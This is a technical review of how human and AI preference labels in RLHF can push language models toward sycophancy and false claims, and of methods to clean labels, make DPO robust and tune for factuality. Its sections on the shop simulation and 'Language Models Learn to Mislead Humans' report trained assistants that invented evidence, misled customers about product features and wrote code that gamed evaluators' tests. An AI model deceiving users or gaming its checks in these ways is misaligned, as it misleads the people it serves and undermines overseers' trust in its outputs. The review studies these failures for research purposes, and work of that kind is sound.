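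A similar formula covers best-of-N sampling, in which a developer draws N responses from the model and keeps the one with the highest reward, without further training. The change in behavior is N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than the given one. A larger N has the same kind of effect as a larger k.

### From labels to a preference for agreement

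Only labels that compare an agreeing response with a correcting one can directly make a reward model favor agreement. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the probability P that raters prefer the agreeing response and convert it to log odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). If the average log odds across pairs is positive, the reward model gives agreement a higher average score, provided that the Bradley-Terry formula fits people's choices. If the formula fits poorly, the average has to be large enough to outweigh the error for this result to hold.

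A simple count of wins can be misleading here. Suppose responses that agree with a false belief win 60% of the time in nine out of ten kinds of pair, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the belief is absurd. They win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log odds are slightly negative (−0.09) because the tenth kind's large negative log odds outweigh the small positive log odds of the other nine.

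It is less clear why raters would favor agreement. They may like a supportive tone even when they don't share the user's mistaken belief, or they may hold the same belief themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, because that person's mistaken belief affects both. The Meta audit's results for Chatbot Arena, where voters judge replies to their own messages, are at least consistent with this.

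The theory also leads to a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is:

λ = max{0, (1/k) · ln(m₁ / m₀)}

In the example where 30% of raters check facts, λ is 0.24, which exactly cancels the reward gap and leaves the falsehood at 30%. Shapira and colleagues proved that this penalty produces the model closest to the ordinary RLHF result among all models that agree no more than the starting model does. It should therefore disturb the other effects of training as little as possible.

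The penalty doesn't make the model more truthful than it was at the start. It also requires developers to know which user beliefs are false and to detect agreement reliably, even when a response agrees only by accepting a question's premise. Training against an imperfect detector may teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues didn't test the exact penalty, though they cite earlier experiments in which a simpler penalty reduced sycophancy.

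They tested how often reward models favor agreement. They used factual questions in which the user either suggests a wrong answer, for example that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, or challenges the model with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

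The researchers then applied best-of-N sampling with a different language model. Larger values of N made the selected answers more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favored agreement, and less sycophantic on the other prompts. This supports the theory, but a match was likely because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers. The 30% to 40% figure is less certain, because the agreeing and correcting responses came from different instructions and may have differed in tone or length. If the agreeing responses were more encouraging, for example, a reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging tone would appear to favor agreement.

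### Why a small average bias can still matter

On most prompts in this test, the reward was higher for correction, and the Meta audit found an average margin of only about two percentage points in favor of unwarranted agreement. But even small margins can have a large effect on the model's answers. A falsehood that wins 52% of comparisons has a reward gap of 0.08, which at k = 10 is enough to raise its share of answers from 30% to 49%.

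An average can also hide larger biases that point in opposite directions. Suppose 35% of prompts are about popular myths, and the falsehood wins 60% of comparisons on those prompts and 45% on the rest. Its average win rate is 50.25%, so an audit of the whole dataset would find almost no bias. But at k = 10, the model gives the falsehood 96% of the time on the myth prompts and 5% of the time on the others. Overall, falsehoods rise from 30% to 37% of answers, and nearly all of them are about the myths.

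This example assumes that the reward model can distinguish the two groups of prompts. If it learned only one general tendency to favor or disfavor agreement, the biases would mostly cancel out. It isn't safe to count on this cancellation, because the language model that Williams and colleagues trained could identify the 2% of simulated users who rewarded harmful encouragement.

Ties also shrink the average margin across the whole dataset, as they did in the Meta audit, so the win rate among pairs that differ is a better guide to the effect of training.

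### Does training on human preferences make models less truthful?

The theory predicts a loss of truthfulness only where the labels favor falsehoods. Li and colleagues looked for such a loss in four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards, using about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They first trained each model to imitate the chosen responses, then applied either RLHF or DPO, and tested it after each stage.

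On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, accuracy fell by 25% on average. This appears to be a relative change, so a model that had answered 40% of the questions correctly would now answer 30% correctly. The paper's ethics result is a relative change too. The share of wrong actions that the models failed to recognize fell from 56.8% to about 39%, which the paper reports as a 31% improvement.

Most of the accuracy loss came from the imitation stage, before the models had learned from any comparisons, so amplification of a biased reward can't explain it. The models may have copied falsehoods in the chosen responses, but the test format could also be responsible, since Chaduvula and colleagues saw a similar fall after a model imitated factually correct answers.

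The small models also had trouble with the format. Li and colleagues asked them to repeat the correct option, and before any training, the smallest model failed to repeat any option 8% of the time. In the paper's sample exchange, a model gives the number of the right option followed by the text of a wrong one.

Format may also explain part of the results on other subjects. Agreement with statements that stereotype a group of people rose from less than 40% to more than 80%, which Li and colleagues attribute to sycophancy. "Yes" was the biased answer in that test, and it was also the correct answer in the ethics test, where every action was wrong. A model that had merely learned to say "yes" more often would therefore look both more prejudiced and more ethical.

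To trace the changes back to the data, the researchers estimated how much each training example contributed to them. They used gradients, which describe how an example pushes the model's parameters, to estimate the effect of giving that example more weight. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the example pushed the model in the direction it actually moved.

For truthfulness, the average score in the imitation stage was 0.075 for Llama-7B and 0.021 for the largest Pythia model. In the later stages, the two models' averages were between −0.018 and 0.036. Li and colleagues interpret low averages as a sign that a few examples caused most of the change. One example they considered harmful asks for the best-selling candy in the United States, and the chosen response avoids the question by remarking that there is a lot of candy. If they are right, removing the few harmful examples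 might restore much of the lost accuracy, but they didn't test this by retraining the models without those examples.

### Judges who can't see the facts

An experiment in a simulated shop provides stronger evidence that labels can teach a model to make false claims. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had an AI assistant advise customers choosing among three products. Only the assistant could see a table of each product's features. Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, made a choice and judged which of two assistants had given better service. They collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training.

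As RLHF progressed, customers' satisfaction rose while the benefit from their purchases fell. The researchers scored each customer's outcome −1 if the product lacked the feature the customer wanted, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and up to 1 if the customer found a suitable product at the lowest price. The average score ended below zero, so customers would have done better on average to buy nothing. In one case, the trained assistant told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

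A follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), measured how often the assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B.

| The product… | Claimed to have the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Has no information listed about it | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

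The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the same features and treated the probabilities of its answers as its beliefs. This is an attempt at the comparison between beliefs and statements that Ouyang and colleagues had no way to make. Training changed the claims much more than the beliefs. To measure the difference, the researchers defined a "Bullshit Index", after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech made without regard for truth:

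index = 1 − |correlation between beliefs and claims|

An index near 0 means the model's claims closely follow its beliefs, and an index near 1 means they are almost unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. The model apparently still had most of the relevant information but had become less likely to report it. However, answers to multiple-choice questions are only a rough measure of belief, especially when training may have changed how the model answers them.

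The best evidence that the labels caused the false claims comes from a comparison in the RLHS study. The researchers repeated the training, but let the simulated customer find out whether the purchase had the desired feature before judging the service. Satisfaction and real benefit then rose together. Both versions optimized the assistant against a judge's preferences, so optimization alone doesn't explain the false claims. The important difference was whether the judge knew the outcome when labeling. The strength of the optimization determined how far the assistant moved toward the behavior that the labels rewarded.

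Liang and colleagues obtained similar results with DPO and in simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice. In a study with real users, the assistants trained with knowledge of outcomes also satisfied and benefited users more. However, no humans labeled the training data, and the shop scenario rewarded dishonesty unusually strongly because customers could check almost nothing before they judged the assistant.

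The effect was weaker outside the shop. In the shop, unsupported claims rose by 55.6% and paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, rose by 57.8%. On a broader test with 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of assistant, they rose by 9.4% and 7.9%. On political questions, both rose by about 4%. A language model counted these cases. It agreed reasonably well with the majority of human judges, but the judges agreed very little with one another. The false claims about product features are more reliable evidence because the researchers could check them against a table of facts.

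### Do people approve more wrong answers after RLHF?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether real evaluators are as easy to mislead as the simulated customer was. They trained a model based on Llama-2-7B to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and to argue for its choice. They tried two reward models for this task, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They trained a second model to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two easiest of a problem's automatic tests, which imitated the simple checks that people tend to run.

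The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering or computer science students. They had three minutes to judge an argument, and could consult the passage, or ten minutes to judge a program, and could run it. They earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The table shows how often they approved wrong answers and how often they misjudged answers overall.

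| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before | After | All answers misjudged, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Evaluators' overall approval of the models' answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while the models' accuracy hardly changed. The evaluators spent at least as much time on the answers as before, so they hadn't become careless. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests that evaluators thought of. One of its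 programs passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

Wen and colleagues also used the same kind of training with a reward for actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

A later review found serious problems with the reading experiments behind these results, which had looked like evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reran part of the study for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the training code cut them off after 482. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened examples didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models weren't given any of the passage.

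The model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognize it. Training could only improve how convincing the argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained model chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and let the trained model reason before answering. They still used a reward model trained on general human preferences. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they hid the passage from the reward model and shortened it for the trained model again, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from access to the full passage, although the newer model or the added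 reasoning was enough to stop accuracy from falling as the reward rose.

Wen and colleagues replied that they restricted the information deliberately, because people with little time can't check a long article either. That is reasonable to study, but the original paper doesn't mention the restrictions and presents the setup as standard RLHF. The reading results are better understood as an extreme case of the arithmetic above, in which nobody who supplies the reward can check the facts. They don't show how much ordinary preference training misleads people.

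The programming experiment had similar but milder problems. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a 384-token limit on the model's programs may have encouraged dense code that was hard to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this experiment or the version of the reading experiment that used the reward model trained on judgments of arguments.

They also didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators. In their corrected reading experiment, the trained model still got 28% of questions wrong, and nobody has measured whether those wrong answers had become more convincing.

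## Finding and treating unreliable labels

UltraFeedback, a GPT-4-labeled dataset used to train many open models, contained a scoring error when it went into wide use. GPT-4 had rated several responses to each prompt on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and had also given each response a written critique and an overall score. In late 2023 the data company Argilla sorted the examples by score and found that some responses with a perfect 10 had harshly negative critiques. Argilla narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples.

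The makers of Zephyr, an open chatbot, had used the overall score to pick the chosen responses. Argilla used the average of the four ratings instead, which changed the chosen response for about 30,000 of roughly 63,000 prompts, according to its *Introducing Notus*. The scoring error can explain only a small part of these changes. In most cases, the judge's overall score and the average of its ratings really did favor different responses. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 study, points out that when the separate ratings conflict, any single verdict requires a choice between values.

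Argilla then trained Notus, which differed from Zephyr only in its preference data. Notus won 91.4% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval and scored 7.30 on MT-Bench, while Zephyr won 90.6% and scored 7.34. Since changing nearly half of the chosen responses barely affected these scores, a good score is weak evidence that the labels are right.

UltraFeedback also contains prompts from TruthfulQA, so training on it exposes models to that test's questions. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI pointed this out, and Argilla warned that the TruthfulQA results of both Notus and Zephyr were probably inaccurate. The dataset's paper, *UltraFeedback* (2023), reports that its makers searched for overlap with three other sources and removed 48 examples as a result. It advises users to check for overlap with their own tests.

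It isn't clear how much the overlap inflates scores. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), training on the 811 TruthfulQA prompts alone slightly lowered a model's truthfulness score, from 56.6 to 55.7, while training on all of UltraFeedback raised it to 69.3. But 811 prompts may be too few to have much effect by themselves. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports a similar problem in a dataset for training reward models. About 5,000 of its prompts may have overlapped with RewardBench, but models trained without them did no worse overall.

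### Ways to find suspect pairs

Argilla found the scoring error by reading examples, which is too slow for a whole dataset. Collecting more labels is expensive. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculated that when opinion is fairly evenly divided, it takes 28 to 97 labels per pair to estimate how often people prefer one response to within 10 percentage points. Developers therefore use automatic methods to pick out suspect pairs.

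The simplest way to find unreliable labels is to use an LLM judge. For example, GPT-4o can score both responses in a pair from 1 to 10, with their order randomized so that position doesn't favor either one. The label is suspect if the rejected response gets the higher score. Checking the 160,000 training pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF this way costs about $350.

Another method uses the dataset to check itself. Developers train several reward models on it, each from a different random start, and calculate the average reward gap for each pair:

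gap = average of [ r(chosen) − r(rejected) ]

Some methods compare the models' scores for the two responses in each pair and treat the pairs where the preferred response has the smallest lead, often a negative one, as suspect. A negative lead means that the label conflicts with what the models learned from the rest of the data. This works for random errors, because most similar pairs have correct labels. It works badly for systematic errors. If most labels favor confident falsehoods, the models learn that preference, and the pairs with negative leads are those where a rater chose the truthful response.

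Developers can avoid this circularity by using reward models trained on other data and checking, as in the HH-RLHF audit described earlier, whether each model scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one. A strict rule flags a pair only when all the models do, and a looser rule flags it when more than half do.

Some heuristics don't judge the label at all. One method tags each prompt by topic and intent, then keeps the prompts with the most tags or with tags not yet in the collection. Another measures how much the prompt helps a language model predict the response:

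IFD = perplexity(response | prompt) / perplexity(response)

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. An instruction-following difficulty (IFD) score above 1 means the prompt made the response harder to predict, so the prompt and response may not belong together. A very low IFD score suggests that the task is too easy to teach the model much. Neither perplexity nor IFD measures whether the response is true.

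Lin and colleagues remove pairs when a reward model gives the two responses similar scores. They had GPT-4 judge 512 HH-RLHF pairs 12 times each. Its judgments matched 83% of the original labels in the fifth of pairs with the largest score differences, but fewer than half in the fifth with the smallest. This filter therefore removes many doubtful labels, but it keeps wrong labels on pairs with large differences because it ignores which response scored higher.

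### Removing a pair or flipping its label

When developers suspect that a pair is mislabeled, they can remove it or swap its chosen and rejected responses. Swapping keeps the data and corrects the error if the label was wrong, but introduces a new error if the label was right.

Suppose 250 of 1,000 labels are wrong and a method flags 200 pairs. The table shows the share of wrong labels afterwards, depending on how many of the flagged labels were wrong.

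| Flagged labels that were wrong | Wrong labels after removal | Wrong labels after flipping |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 200 | 21.3% | 29.0% |
| 120 of 200 | 16.3% | 21.0% |
| 190 of 200 | 7.5% | 7.0% |

Flipping flagged labels improves the data only if more than half of them are wrong. Removing them improves the data whenever their error rate is higher than the overall error rate, which is 25% here. In this example, flipping leaves a smaller share of errors than removal only when at least 92% of the flagged labels are wrong.

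The example also leaves out pairs where both responses are false or harmful, which flipping can't fix.

### A comparison of 13 methods

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods in their benchmark, PrefCleanBench. They used four datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF (responses to harmful prompts, labeled by people and AI together) and HelpSteer2 (a human-labeled dataset with only 8,677 training pairs).

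For each cleaned dataset and for the original data, they trained Llama-3-8B to imitate the chosen responses and then applied DPO. A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the trained models' answers. GPT-4o also compared the answers that models trained on cleaned and original data gave to 200 test prompts.

The table shows average rewards for the main methods. The voting committee had six public reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench and showed no sign of the kind of leak described above.

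| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |
| GPT-4o judge, remove | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
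| GPT-4o judge, flip | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.248 | 4.114 | 6.125 | 5.207 |
| Keep prompts with most tags | 6.720 | 4.001 | 7.034 | 6.518 |

Removing pairs by majority vote gave the highest reward on all four datasets. In GPT-4o's comparisons, the resulting models won or tied 65% to 77% of the time. These rates overstate the models' advantage because they include ties, so two equally good models would both score above 50% if they ever tied. For example, flipping labels by majority vote on PKU-SafeRLHF gave a win-or-tie rate of 55% even though the reward fell by half.

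That fall is the most dramatic result against flipping, but flipping may not have caused it. Removing the pairs flagged by a unanimous vote cut the reward to 3.273, while removing the larger group flagged by a majority vote, which includes all of those pairs, raised it to 8.478. Label quality can't easily explain both results. The three scores near 3.2 could come from training runs that failed in a similar way. The paper gives only one score for each setting and doesn't report how much repeated runs vary. Two other reward models also gave the three low-scoring models low scores, so those models' answers probably were worse.

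The overall pattern across the four datasets is stronger evidence. Five of the methods for finding suspect pairs were tested with both removal and flipping, which gives 20 comparisons. Removal led to a higher reward than flipping in 16 of them. Removal also beat no cleaning in 13, while flipping did so in only three, once by just 0.005.

Yeh and Li looked at 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it hadn't. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. The responses were often generic or made up, so the model would have learned little from either label. Some flagged labels were correct, and flipping them made them wrong.

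In HH-RLHF, flipping the labels that all six models disagreed with worked better than removing them (6.842 against 6.278). This fits the audit of that dataset, where labels that every reward model and most annotators disagreed with were usually plain mistakes.

It is less clear why the committee did better than GPT-4o. Yeh and Li found that the two disagreed mostly on pairs of similar quality, including pairs where both responses were harmful. They argue that a single judge has to pick one response and so keeps about half of these pairs, while a committee gives mixed votes and removes more. But if six models vote at random, at least four of them oppose the label only 34% of the time, so the committee would remove fewer pairs than a single judge that guesses. The committee's models may instead be better judges of these datasets.

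Better labels may not explain all of the gains. Keeping the 6,000 prompts with the most tags raised the reward on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, although this method doesn't involve checking labels. Small differences in reward are also hard to interpret. When Yeh and Li removed 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of HH-RLHF by reward gap, the rewards were 6.143, 5.931, 6.333 and 6.057, with no clear trend. The main table uses the best of these four settings, which makes filtering by reward gap look better.

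Removal by majority vote also worked in most other settings. Yeh and Li repeated it with seven other training algorithms, and the reward rose in 26 of 28 cases. In one of the two exceptions, the reward on HelpSteer2 fell from 6.920 to 4.305 with the CPO algorithm. With four other base models, of 1 to 7 billion parameters, the reward rose every time on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. On UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 it rose in only three of eight cases, once by just 0.004. The method is therefore a reasonable default for the first two datasets, but the evidence for the other two is weak.

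### Correcting for errors during training

Instead of looking for wrong labels, developers can leave them in the data and change the training formula to allow for them. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that chance flips each label with the same probability e, which is below one half. Write ℓ(A, B) for the ordinary DPO loss when A is the chosen response and B the rejected one. For a pair labeled W over L, their robust loss is:

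robust loss = [ (1 − e) · ℓ(W, L) − e · ℓ(L, W) ] / (1 − 2e)

To see why this works, suppose A is really the preferred response. With probability 1 − e the label is right, so W is A. With probability e it is flipped, so W is B. The average robust loss is then:

[ ((1 − e)² − e²) · ℓ(A, B) + (e(1 − e) − e(1 − e)) · ℓ(B, A) ] / (1 − 2e)

The second term is zero. In the first term, (1 − e)² − e² equals 1 − 2e, which cancels the denominator and leaves ℓ(A, B), the loss on the correct label. The robust loss is therefore unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss clean data would give, even though nobody knows which labels are wrong.

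For example, suppose 20% of labels are flipped and the model gives the correct order a probability of 74%. The ordinary loss is 0.30 for a correct label and 1.35 for a flipped one, so it averages 0.51 over all labels. The robust loss is −0.05 for a correct label and 1.70 for a flipped one, so it averages 0.30, the same as the ordinary loss on clean data.

An older method, conservative DPO, adds the two losses instead of subtracting one from the other. This makes the model less certain about every label but doesn't remove the bias. The robust loss instead pushes harder on every pair, including the wrong ones. It relies on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones, so that the net push is in the right direction.

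The correction requires more data. For a simplified class of models, Chowdhury and colleagues proved a bound under which robust training needs about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many pairs as ordinary DPO on clean data, where e is the fraction of labels that are flipped. That is 1.6 times as many if 10% of labels are flipped, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

A test of the robust loss used movie reviews, with GPT-2 large as the model and a sentiment classifier as the source of correct labels. With 40% of the labels flipped, the average reward was 0.88 for ordinary DPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO and 0.99 for the robust loss, as high as with clean data.

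In real data the flip rate is unknown. For HH-RLHF, Chowdhury and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 and chose 0.1 because that value gave the best predictions of the test labels, which probably share the training data's errors. With that setting, Llama-2-7B's win rate improved by 51% over the starting model, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO.

In PrefCleanBench, the robust loss without cleaning scored below ordinary DPO on all four datasets, for example 4.240 against 6.001 on HH-RLHF. A poorly chosen flip rate may explain this. Removing pairs by majority vote raised the robust loss's reward on every dataset, so cleaning and the robust loss can be combined.

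If labeling errors are systematic, the correction can make them worse. In the previous section's example of two datasets that look alike, the favored answer won 56% of comparisons in both. With e set to 0.4, the robust loss corrects this 56% to 80%, since (0.56 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.8. In the dataset with random flips, this restores the true answer's real support. In the dataset where most raters don't check facts, it raises the false answer's support to 80% and widens the reward gap in its favor from 0.24 to 1.39.

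### Later versions of robust training

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, allow the flip rate to vary from pair to pair. Their method, FA-DPO, estimates it from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable they are to the model and the rewards that DPO implies for them. The loss for each pair is:

loss = −log[ (1 − e) · p + e · (1 − p) ]

Here e is the estimated flip rate for that pair, and p is the model's probability that the label is correct. If e is 0.5, the pair has no effect on training. If e is above 0.5, training pushes the model towards the response labeled as rejected, which in effect flips the label.

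To test it, Xu and colleagues flipped labels in UltraFeedback, using a rule that chose which ones to flip based on features of the text. The table shows how often Pythia-1B, a small model, then ranked clean test pairs correctly.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

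With 40% of labels flipped, the robust loss did worse than guessing. The errors were concentrated in certain kinds of pair, where they could outnumber the correct labels. With Llama-3.1-8B and the same share of errors, robust DPO reached 64% and FA-DPO 79%.

These tests favor FA-DPO because the researchers generated the errors with the same general kind of rule that it tries to learn. In a harder test, they let it use only the lengths, but length was also one of the features they used to generate the errors. None of FA-DPO's features measures whether an answer is true.

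Swapping the two responses also leaves the features unchanged, so FA-DPO can learn that labels on long answers are unreliable, but not that raters favor the longer answer. It is impossible to tell from the labels alone whether a consistent pattern is an error or a real preference. The proof that the method finds the right flip rates assumes that the model already predicts people's true preferences accurately.

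*Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) extends the correction for random flips to preference data with two dimensions. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) assumes that an attacker can flip a limited number of labels, and trims the training objective to limit the damage. Its guarantees account for both the flips that survive trimming and the distortion that trimming causes in clean data, but they apply only to a simplified, log-linear class of models. In experiments on SHP, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, trimming worked well against attacks on the most influential pairs. Trimming suits deliberate falsehoods better than a random-flip correction, which barely helped in the PoisonBench tests, but it still requires the number of false labels to be limited.

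### Errors that the judges share

Most of these cleaning methods check one judge's preferences against another's, so they can miss errors that both make. Suppose six reward models each judge 20% of pairs wrongly. If their errors are independent, four or more of them will disagree with a correct label only 1.7% of the time. If they all make the same errors, this will happen 20% of the time.

Cleaning can make preference data worse when the reward models used to check the labels share the raters' errors. Suppose raters compared a cautious true answer with a confident false one in 100 pairs and chose the false answer in 56. If the reward models also score the false answers higher, their scores will contradict the 44 correct labels. Removing those labels leaves 56 pairs that all favor the false answer, and flipping them makes all 100 pairs favor it.

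The six models in PrefCleanBench are not very diverse, since three are built on Google's Gemma 2 and three on Meta's Llama 3. The reward model that scored the results is also built on a Llama model, Llama 3.1. GPT-4o served as both a cleaner and an evaluator.

Some evidence weakens this objection. Removal by majority vote also mostly scored best under two more reward models, though both were again built on Llama 3. GPT-4o didn't favor models trained on data it had filtered itself, which won or tied only 49% of the time on HH-RLHF. Yeh and Li also report significant agreement between GPT-4o's verdicts and human ones on 50 HH-RLHF prompts. This makes it less likely that the gains are a quirk of the judges, but people who compare two answers without checking facts can share the judges' preference for a confident falsehood. Yeh and Li acknowledge that without known correct labels they can't measure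 how many errors a method finds or how many good labels it discards, and they suggest building a test set with partly verified labels.

Few studies have measured the truthfulness of models trained on cleaned data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) removed pairs whose labels conflicted with a reward model, then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on the filtered and unfiltered versions of several datasets. Filtering improved results on almost all of the paper's benchmarks, which include TruthfulQA. This is encouraging, but it is stronger evidence of a general improvement than of a gain in truthfulness. UltraFeedback also contains TruthfulQA prompts, which complicates any result that involves that dataset.

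Argilla's correction of UltraFeedback had the opposite result. Notus, trained on the corrected data, scored 54.4 on TruthfulQA, below the 57.5 of Zephyr, which was trained on the original data, even though truthfulness was one of the four ratings that Argilla averaged. Fixing an obvious scoring error in a dataset can therefore fail to visibly improve truthfulness. The lower score doesn't show that the correction made Notus less truthful, because both models had trained on some of the test's questions.

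## Adding truth labels to preference pairs

A truth label records whether a response is factually correct, regardless of how much judges like it. Comparing judges' preferences can't provide this information, because judges may all prefer a false response. Human truth labels are expensive. Professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes to check one short biography written by a language model, and checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000. Researchers have therefore used language models to do most of the checking.

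### Counting the true claims in a biography

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so checking it starts with splitting it into single claims. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) does this with an existing method, FActScore. GPT-3.5 lists the claims in a response, and a small Llama model trained for fact-checking then checks whether the relevant Wikipedia article supports each one. The score is the share of claims that the article supports.

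One of their examples is a biography of the musician Yo-Yo Ma with many mistakes. It yields at least six claims.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| He was born in 1951 | False (1955) |
| He was born in Paris | True |
| He is a flutist | False (cellist) |
| He has performed at the Sydney Opera House | Depends on whether the article mentions it |
| Lang Lang, with whom he worked, is a violinist | False (pianist) |
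| His career began when he was ten | False (he was performing at seven) |

If the article mentions the Opera House, the biography scores 2 out of 6, or 33%. If it doesn't, the biography scores 17%, even if the concert took place. Suppose the model also writes, "Yo-Yo Ma is a cellist who was born in Paris in 1953." Two of these three claims are true, so this response scores 67% and becomes the chosen response, even though the birth year is wrong.

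Many subjects have no good reference text. For these, Tian and colleagues estimate truth from the model's own confidence. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "When was Yo-Yo Ma born?", and the model answers it 20 times. Suppose 14 answers say 1955 and six say 1953. If the model is well calibrated, an answer it gives 70% of the time is right 70% of the time. In the published version of the paper (2024), Tian and colleagues use such an example to calculate the chance that a randomly drawn answer is right:

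0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

The response's score is the average over all its claims. This score depends on the question, not the answer, so a biography that gives the year as 1953 gets the same 0.58 as one that gives 1955. The method therefore favors responses that stick to subjects the model has learned well. It also fails on common myths, because a model that has learned a myth will repeat it with confidence.

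### FactTune

Tian and colleagues used these scores to build preference pairs without human labels. Their method, FactTune, samples ten biographies of each person from the model and compares every biography with every other, which gives up to 45 pairs per person. The higher-scoring response in each pair is the chosen one, and they train the model on these pairs with DPO. They repeated this with questions about medical conditions. The table shows the average number of true and false claims per response for Llama-2-7B, from the first version of their paper.

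| Training | Biographies: true / false | Share true | Medical answers: true / false | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Meta's own RLHF (Llama-2-Chat) | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6% |
| FactTune, checked against Wikipedia | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |
| FactTune, model's confidence | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |

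The published version used more test questions. It reports error rates 53% lower than Llama-2-Chat's on biographies and 50% lower on medical questions.

Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to label the training pairs and to grade the results, so the model might have learned to score well without becoming more accurate. To check this, they hired people to count the errors in answers from an older Llama model. These reviewers found that the share of correct facts in its biographies rose from 58% to 85%, so most of the gain looks real. The answers also became plainer, and GPT-4 rated them less conversational than the originals in about three-quarters of a small sample.

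The training and test questions were of the same kind, though. In *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024), Yuan, Chen and colleagues tested models after several kinds of factuality training and found little benefit on questions from other domains. They concluded that this was because training had changed the models too little rather than too much, and proposed adding preferences between individual facts.

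### FLAME

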